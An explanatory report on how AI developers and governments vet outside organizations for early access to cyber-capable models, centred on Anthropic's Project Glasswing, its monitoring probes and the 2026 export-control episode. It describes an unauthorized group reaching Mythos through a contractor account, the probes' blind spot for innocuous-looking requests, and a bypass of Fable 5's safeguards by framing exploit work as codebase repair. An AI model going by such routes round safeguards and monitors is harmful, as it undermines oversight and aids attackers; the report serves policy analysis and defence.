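# Vetting outside organizations for pre-release access to dangerous AI models

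## What pre-release access is and who asks for it

Pre-release access is permission for an outside organization to use an AI model that is not available to the public. The developer, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, may grant it for a few weeks before a public launch or in place of one. A partner is any outside organization with this permission, whatever its purpose. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with chosen partners. OpenAI said that people needed time to assess what such models could do.

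In 2026 the practice spread to the most capable models. In June OpenAI gave about 20 partners approved by the US government access to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model, before anyone else (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). At the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). During such a pause, outsiders can legitimately use a new model only with the company's permission.

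Developers have practical reasons to give outsiders early access. Their own testers work under commercial pressure and have blind spots. A model that finds security holes can also help fix them, so the people who maintain important software benefit from having it before attackers get something equivalent. Governments want to know how a model could affect national security before it is widely available.

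### Evaluators, defenders and governments

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, separates these three kinds of partner in its June 2026 commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. This matters for vetting because each kind needs something different from the model.

An evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities or unsafe behavior. Some tests ask whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Others look for deception or try to break the model's safeguards. The evaluator needs a version close to the one the developer will release, information about how the developer built and tested it, and time. Time is often short. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI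 Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and so mostly catch obvious problems. During a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model, leaving the evaluator with results for a version that nobody will use.

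Developers have begun to let some evaluators in much earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. They are to have access comparable to an employee's, including observing models during training and talking to staff directly (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed including embedded evaluators in legislation (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). OpenAI also promised outside testing during training, but it had named no partner and set no terms when it announced this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026).

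A defender uses the model to find and fix weaknesses in software or infrastructure. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner program for its Mythos model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a preview of Mythos to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities. The figure does not show how many of the flaws were serious or how many Mozilla would have found anyway, but it gives an idea of how much work a head start allows. A defender needs a model that will do attack-like work on request, because attackers and defenders search for exploitable flaws in much the same way. It also needs enough lead time to write and ship the repairs, but it has little need to know how the model works internally.

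Early access is also worth money and prestige. The US executive order of June 2026 uses the term "trusted partner" for an organization selected for early access to certain models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership in this group as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Vetters therefore have to check whether an organization seeking access for defense has anything important to protect.

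Governments want to assess models for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its US counterpart has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. They need much the same things as an evaluator, plus a secure setting where they can compare the results with classified information. But a government may also be the developer's regulator or customer, and RUSI reports that this makes developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access. A government may also decide who else gets access, as the US government did with OpenAI's 20 partners.

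Some applicants fit none of these groups well. Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, worries about a growing gap between the models a developer's employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers. Part of the worry is that only researchers with the newest models could direct a great deal of AI labor at safety problems. Outside researchers may therefore want a model more as a research assistant than as an object of study.

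### Access levels

An access level describes how much of a model a partner can examine. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access (the partner sees only the model's outputs), grey-box access (it sees some of the internals) and white-box access (it sees all of them). They count access to a model without safeguards as black-box, because the partner still sees only outputs. For vetting, this kind of access should be listed separately, because it gives the partner a tool that will help with an attack.

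| Access level | What the partner can do | A task this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers, with safeguards on | Look for wordings that trick the model into ignoring its safety training |
| Safeguards removed | Query a version without the training or filters that block harmful requests | Find out whether a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack would be able to plan one |
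| Partial internals | See some of the numbers behind each answer, or train the model further on the partner's own data | Measure the probability of a rare harmful answer |
| Full parameters | Inspect and change the values that make up the model | Search for internal patterns that accompany lying |

Access to partial internals can reveal harmful behavior that queries alone may miss. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who can only send queries could ask 1,000 times and still have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can see the answer's probability directly. Further training can also bring out harmful behavior that ordinary prompts leave hidden, which gives a better estimate of the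 worst the model can do.

A developer can give a partner full access without handing over a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the partner can run many deep tests through a controlled interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or can work on the developer's premises. This matters a great deal for vetting, because a developer can switch off a partner's account but can't recall a file it has handed over.

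Nobody has settled how much access is enough. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. An earlier paper, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), suggests giving each researcher the minimum access that the work requires. The paper's interviews with researchers showed that this minimum varies greatly between fields. On that principle, a software company looking for bugs in its own code has no claim to the model's parameters, however trustworthy it is.

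### What can go wrong

The most obvious danger is that the partner misuses the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a version without safeguards to help carry out a cyberattack. They treat this as an extreme case and consider leaks from partners unlikely too.

Theft and leakage have a longer record. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its parameters, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes this case in a broader classification of access risks. It also describes an August 2025 attack in which thieves stole the login tokens of a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases, then took large volumes of data. Attackers who steal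 a partner's credentials can do this even when the partner is loyal.

Members of a private chat group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from earlier leaked information. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, called a leak nearly inevitable because about 40 companies had access, and thousands of their staff probably did too. His general point holds, since if each of the 40 companies had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 55 percent. But the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so stricter vetting of the 40 companies would not have stopped it.

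Pressure from a foreign state is harder to document. An honest company can become a dangerous partner if a government can give orders to its owners or threaten staff whose families are within its reach. US agencies that screen companies for this risk, such as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), look at who holds power over an organization as well as what it has done. Foreign control is the power of a foreign person or state to decide an organization's important matters, whether or not anyone uses that power. A beneficial owner is the person or state that ultimately owns or controls an organization, behind any companies or funds in between. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored actors as a main threat in every category of deliberate attack they describe, though they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and not all of their examples involve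 outside testing. Lindner went further and said that China must already have breached Mythos, but his only argument was that a chat group had done so.

A partner can also copy a model's abilities without stealing anything. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek allegedly misused an ordinary customer interface, so the risk exists even when a partner can only send queries. Access to the model's probabilities adds to the risk, because a partner can use them to work out parts of the model's design.

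Testing can also be biased if the partner is too close to the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers can substantially influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the public gets to read. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation work, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic's. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting period when people move between the two sides. A security check does not cover any of this, because a firm with clean ownership and strong security can still go easy on a client.

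### The two errors of vetting

A vetting process can admit a dangerous partner or exclude a needed one. The harm from wrongly admitting someone depends mostly on the access level. If the partner can only query the model, the developer can close the account and contain some of the damage. If the parameters leak, as LLaMA's did, the loss is permanent, and everyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

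The harm from wrongly excluding a partner depends on its group. If a capable evaluator is excluded, a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until the model is public. The same can happen if an evaluator is admitted but sees too little, and wrongly reports that the model is safe. Excluding a defender leaves vulnerabilities in software that other people rely on. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-driven attacks. These companies are also less likely to be on a developer's list. RUSI expects excluded countries to invest in their own models or turn to Chinese models that anyone can download. *Model Access Should Be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warns of significant risks from governing access badly, and Hurel and colleagues cite it for the point that overly strict policies could centralize power and stifle research.

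The harm from wrongly granting access is easier to see than the harm from wrongly refusing it. A leak makes the news and someone can be blamed for it, but when an excluded company would have found a flaw, nothing shows that the flaw was missed because of the exclusion. Officials and developers who fear blame will therefore tend to refuse too often.

Admitting an applicant makes sense when the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit, or p × H < (1 − p) × B, where p is the probability that the applicant is dangerous, H is the harm it would do if so, and B is the benefit it would bring if not. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the applicant must be at least 99 percent likely to be safe. If the harm is only ten times the benefit, about 91 percent is enough. A vetting body can't measure these quantities precisely, but it can use background checks to improve its estimate of p. It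 can also reduce H by granting a lower level of access, which doesn't reduce B if the applicant's task doesn't need deeper access.

Conditions on the partner's conduct can reduce H too. A mitigation agreement is a set of binding conditions that an organization accepts to reduce a security risk and gain approval. For model access, the conditions might include accounts that expire on a fixed date, a log of everything the partner does, screening of individual staff, or a rule that the most sensitive work happens only on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues report that other industries routinely use such measures. They also note that somebody at the developer has to set up and supervise the controls, and that companies may lack people with the experience or time to do it.

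## Project Glasswing, where Anthropic chose the partners itself

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to defenders it chose itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and in June Anthropic invited about 150 more.

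Anthropic itself decided to hold the model back. Even its voluntary safety policy did not require this, according to the *System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on the model.

### What the partners received

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic ran the model on widely used software and found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into full control of the machine. The maintainers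 of all three projects have since patched these flaws.

Outside testers' results were more mixed. The model was the first to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders and little monitoring. The model failed a second simulation, of a network that runs industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. These results were therefore stronger evidence of danger to poorly defended companies than to well-defended ones, though the testers stressed that the model might have achieved more in a longer run.

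Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Of this, $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

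By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company did not say how many had been fixed, and it acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the software became.

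The original confidentiality terms made this problem worse because they restricted what partners could tell outsiders who ran the same vulnerable software. US congressman Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to drop the parts that blocked responsible sharing (Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*). In May Anthropic loosened the terms to let partners share findings with other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, provided they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure (The Next Web, *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*).

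### The criteria Anthropic stated

Anthropic's first criterion was whether an organization maintained critical software. In April it described the additional organizations as ones that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, and in June it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic.

Anthropic also estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This was not a strict minimum, and Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimates. It also wanted to fill gaps in the first group. The June group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, with members in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those given access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more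 organizations* (2026).

Finally, each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

The first two criteria measure how much good a partner could do with the model, not whether the partner is safe. An organization whose code serves 100 million people is also a place where an intruder or a disloyal employee could do unusual damage, especially with access to Mythos. Only the security requirements address that risk, and good security mainly protects against outsiders. It does much less to stop a partner whose owners want to misuse the model, or whose government can force it to do so.

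Anthropic published little beyond this. It declined to name the 150 additional participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). It did not set out the security requirements, explain who made the decisions, say how many organizations it had turned down or mention any check on ownership in either announcement. In the system card, it called the partners "carefully vetted" but did not describe the vetting. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), but outsiders cannot tell whether the lobbying worked.

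### Monitoring and permitted uses

The terms limited partners to defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own systems, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and carry out penetration tests, in which a team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weak points.

To watch for misuse, Anthropic used probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activity. The probes looked for three kinds of request:

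- prohibited uses that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm
- high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as developing an exploit (a working method of attack)
- common uses with some potential for harm, such as searching for vulnerabilities

When a probe detected one of these, Anthropic did not block the exchange, reasoning that the release was small and that blocking would hinder defenders. For a general release, it planned to block the first kind of request and, in many or most cases, the second. Anthropic relaxed only the cyber safeguards for partners and kept the filters for biological and chemical weapons.

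This made the choice of partners very important. Anthropic could notice an attack and close the account, but by then the partner might already have a working exploit.

### The contractor incident

The chat group that got into Mythos on launch day had been using it for two weeks when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on April 21. Its members use Discord to look for information about unreleased models. The contractor in the group had worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had permission to use some of those models through that company.

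The format of Anthropic's online addresses for other models, leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models, helped the group find Mythos. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length, adds that the group stuck to harmless tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. A source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

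Most of this account comes from one anonymous person, but that person backed it up with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and said it had no sign the activity had spread further (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026)).

Listing every outside account and testing which models each could open would have been more useful than checking the evaluation company's ownership or the worker's background. The ownership check would probably have found nothing wrong, and the background check might have found nothing either, since joining a chat group about AI models isn't a crime. If the account worked as described, testing it would have shown that permission for ordinary evaluation work also gave access to Mythos. Anthropic could then have approved named people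 for each model separately.

A check on suppliers should also have picked up the Mercor breach. Once Anthropic knew that the format of its addresses had leaked, it could have changed them. But that would only have slowed the group down, because keeping an address secret doesn't stop someone who finds it from getting in.

The misuse probes were poorly suited to catching this group because they looked for dangerous requests, and a request for a simple website isn't dangerous. Comparing the accounts in use with a list of approved people would have been more likely to work. Every Glasswing partner has its own contractors, so a developer that vets only the partner can miss the person who logs in. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, similarly told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release failed at its weakest link before the model's abilities became relevant.

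### The White House objection

A week later the US government tried to limit the program. An official said on April 29 that members of the administration had told Anthropic they disagreed with its plan to give roughly 70 more companies and organizations access (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The expansion would have brought the total to about 120.

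The officials objected because they worried about misuse, more so after the recent leak, and because they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's own work with the model (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems, was already using it. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among those who believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional parties with the government (quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

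Only the misuse concern relates to vetting. The concern about computing power was about the government's priority for access. In these reports, officials did not single out any of the 70 as untrustworthy. They argued that a larger group is riskier, which is true of any expansion and doesn't help to decide between applicants.

The government was also in an awkward position to judge impartially. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two sides were in court. Meanwhile, the White House was looking for a way to bring the company back into government work.

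In June Anthropic went ahead with about 150 new organizations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. It said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks beforehand. Neither side has explained in these accounts what changed. It could have been the security requirements, the choice of organizations or more computing power. Officials evidently influenced the list before there was a public standard for how they should do so.

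### From invitations to applications

A week after the June expansion, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and it went to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing (Anthropic). From then on, an organization applying for Mythos was mostly asking Anthropic to remove restrictions from a model the public could already use.

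In August Anthropic found a way to help defenders without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how security products could run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. Customers cannot ask for an exploit because they never write to the model. This is shallower access than sending queries, and it may be enough for many companies. The vetting then falls mainly on the firm that builds the product.

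Since October, security teams have been able to apply for direct access through the Cyber Verification Program. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
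| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. According to a later version of its help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, a penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from its work, such as a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

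These documents are good evidence that a firm exists and knows its trade, but weaker evidence of whose interests it serves. A hostile state could meet the list by setting up a small testing firm, hiring two qualified people and waiting a year. Anthropic warns that meeting the list doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer could still stop such a firm. The security controls are a weaker check because applicants attest to them themselves. For Red Team Access, these controls include background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins.

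The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* went further than anything the company had published about Glasswing by listing reasons an organization might not get access. The organization's main business might not be defense, or Anthropic might be unable to confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers the legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities elsewhere, and the risk that someone compels the organization to give access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. US agencies worry about similar risks of diversion and compulsion when they review foreign owners, but Anthropic did not say how it assesses either risk.

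Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access in depth. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without needing new approval for current models. The tier may therefore include both companies that Anthropic picked by its unpublished process in April and newcomers that had to pass the joint review. Anthropic also now advises that most critical infrastructure operators need only Defense Access. If each user should get the least access that the work requires, some Glasswing members may belong in a lower tier.

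Approval covers only a partner's use of the model on its own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. The firm's own staff must do the work, and the client sees only the finished result. A partner that serves clients without permission can be removed from the program.

OpenAI began relying on applications at an earlier stage. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to users who passed identity checks like those banks run on customers (CyberScoop). With GPT-5.5 it offered three levels of access: the ordinary model, a version with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, which required stronger verification and tighter account controls (OpenAI). The company now calls its trusted access program Daybreak. At the Daybreak Blue level, its regular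 models refuse fewer requests from verified defenders (OpenAI).

When deciding on a request, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen the wider security field. The last criterion resembles Anthropic's interest in how many people depend on a Glasswing partner, but it gives a small research team a better chance, because a team that publishes its methods can help many defenders without maintaining any important software.

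### Should the developer choose?

Speed is the best argument for letting the developer choose. Anthropic first let its own staff use an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24. Six weeks later, about 50 outside organizations were taking part, and some had already been using the model for several weeks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A three-month review by an outside body would have taken a quarter to a half of that head start.

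The developer also knows the model best. It can see which requests are dangerous, watch how partners use their accounts and adjust the safeguards for each tier. The idea of returning patches without giving access to the model depends on this knowledge. A government office would have to get most of that knowledge from the developer.

But the developer has a commercial interest in the result. Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while still earning money from them, at a time when both were considering going public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Any sensible list would probably have included these three, since so much of the world's software depends on them. Smaller partners are harder to judge. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell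 security products, and a competitor left off the list could lose business to them and never learn why. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Altman is a competitor, but he had a point that a restricted launch can also be good advertising.

Developers can't see classified intelligence either. Anthropic can look up a company's registration and inspect its certificates, but it can't find out on its own whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the company's directors. The joint reviews for Specialized Access may partly make up for this. They don't help with Red Team Access, where up to 75 people per organization can develop exploits, unless Anthropic also consults the government there.

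A rejected applicant has little recourse. It can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. For a security firm that has built a service on the model, losing access could be worse than never having had it. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be the best place for such large security projects. If that body also handled access, it could hear appeals from rejected applicants and from partners that lose their place, as the South Korean phone company SK Telecom later did.

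## SK Telecom and the June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic admitted SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, to Project Glasswing at the start of June 2026 and removed it less than two weeks later at the White House's request. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models without a license. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

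The department did this with an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a named export needs a license. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June 2026 order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Part of the sequence is on the public record, and part comes from people who would not give their names.

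| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations to Glasswing, SK Telecom among them | Anthropic's announcement; Korean press for the names |
| Between June 2 and June 12 | The White House asks Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, and Anthropic does so at once | Unnamed sources in press reports |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's announcement |
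| By June 12 | The government learns that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic's account; unnamed sources for who told the government |
| June 12 | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic shuts off both models | The letter, which Bloomberg published |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts a list of organizations for Mythos 5 | A second letter, which Axios saw |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls | Public statements by both sides |

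### How SK Telecom lost its place

In *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership*, Shin (2026) named four Korean organizations in the June 2 group: SK Telecom, the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body. They had reportedly received login details but had not yet begun to use the model actively. If so, SK Telecom probably learned little or nothing from Mythos before it lost access.

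The explanation for the removal comes from White House officials who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, and *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relays their account. Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organizations, which it approved. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more had access but did not name them for several days, and in that time officials began to consider export controls. Officials eventually found among the names a Korean telecom company they suspected of ties to China.

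The officials were therefore unhappy about the order of events as well as about one company. They said 50 organizations had access before the government saw their names, so it could object only afterwards. But no published rule required Anthropic to submit names, and Anthropic said it had cooperated closely on the expansion.

WIRED later named the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. WIRED also reported that nobody threatened export controls when the White House asked for the removal. That account and the Post's can both be true if officials were considering controls without telling Anthropic. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* gives a reason for some caution about the Post's story. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, is also Amazon's executive chairman, and the main rival explanation for the June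 12 order is Amazon's complaint about Fable 5.

### SK Telecom's ties to China

SK Telecom does very little business in China. Tom's Hardware, citing the company's annual report, puts SK Telecom's 2024 revenue there at about $1.9 million and its staff there at seven. That revenue is less than 0.02 percent of the company's annual total of about 17 trillion won (roughly $11 billion). SK Telecom's 2025 sustainability report also lists a holding company in Beijing.

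SK Telecom used to have much closer ties to China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. The two companies formed a joint venture called UNISK in 2004. Two years later SK Telecom bought $1 billion of China Unicom bonds, which converted into about 6.6 percent of the shares, and in 2009 it sold the stake for $1.3 billion. It still holds an investment of about $17 million in UNISK.

SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK Telecom and SK hynix, has far more at stake in China than the carrier does, because its affiliates have large interests there in semiconductors, energy and other industries. Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to the group rather than to the carrier's own business. This is a reasonable guess, but the anonymous officials did not say which ties worried them.

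SK Telecom denied the allegation, telling a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to China. In The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, it said that nobody had confirmed the anonymous claims and that there was no basis for linking it with China. The claim of "no ties" is overstated, because SK Telecom has a Beijing subsidiary. But the known shareholdings are all SK companies' stakes in Chinese assets, and none gives a Chinese owner power over SK Telecom.

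China could still pressure SK Group by threatening its factories and investments. Fortune (2024) reported that Korean officials feared penalties from Beijing if they tightened chip controls while Samsung and SK hynix still operated in China. This argument applies more strongly to those two companies than to SK Telecom, which has seven employees in China. Anthropic admitted both in the same round as SK Telecom, but the reports of the White House request mention only SK Telecom.

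The officials may have had intelligence about SK Telecom itself, or they may have considered a phone network more sensitive than a chip factory. The company's large data breach in 2025 would have been another reason to hesitate. A third Korean carrier, LG Uplus, uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which some reviewers would also count as a tie to China. LG Uplus said it had never applied for Mythos. Until the government says what kind of tie disqualifies a company, SK Telecom can't rebut the charge, and other applicants can't tell whether they have the same problem.

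SK Telecom also owns part of Anthropic. Digital Today reports that the company paid $100 million for about 2 percent in August 2023 and that later share issues reduced this to about 0.3 percent. It also reports that SK Telecom announced a further investment on June 10, two days before the order. In Herald Business' *SK Telecom reappraised as AI play from defensive telecom stock*, the brokerage Hana Securities estimates the stake at $2.9 billion, or about 17 percent of SK Telecom's market value. This gives SK Telecom a strong reason to guard the model, since a leak could damage its investment.

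But Samsung and SK hynix are also investors, so three of the four Korean organizations owned part of the company that selected them. All three would probably have met Glasswing's criteria without those stakes, but a developer that chooses its own partners should disclose them.

Anthropic continued to do business with SK Telecom after removing it. On June 17 it opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement with the Korean science ministry that named SK Telecom among its local partners.

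### The Amazon report and the shutdown

Amazon's complaint concerned the public model, not Glasswing's choice of partners. Amazon researchers had found that they could get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the administration himself.

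The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, by then the White House's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. It later reported that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. However, Amazon's alarm is hard to attribute to rivalry, because it is Anthropic's largest investor and had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

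The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

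Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model to be unavailable all along. One official had told Axios that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. If so, nationality was only a convenient legal basis for the order, which is therefore poor evidence of whom the government distrusts.

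Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before Congress in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, so the letter, which shut off two models worldwide, received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary application does.

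Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the controls on June 26. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30.

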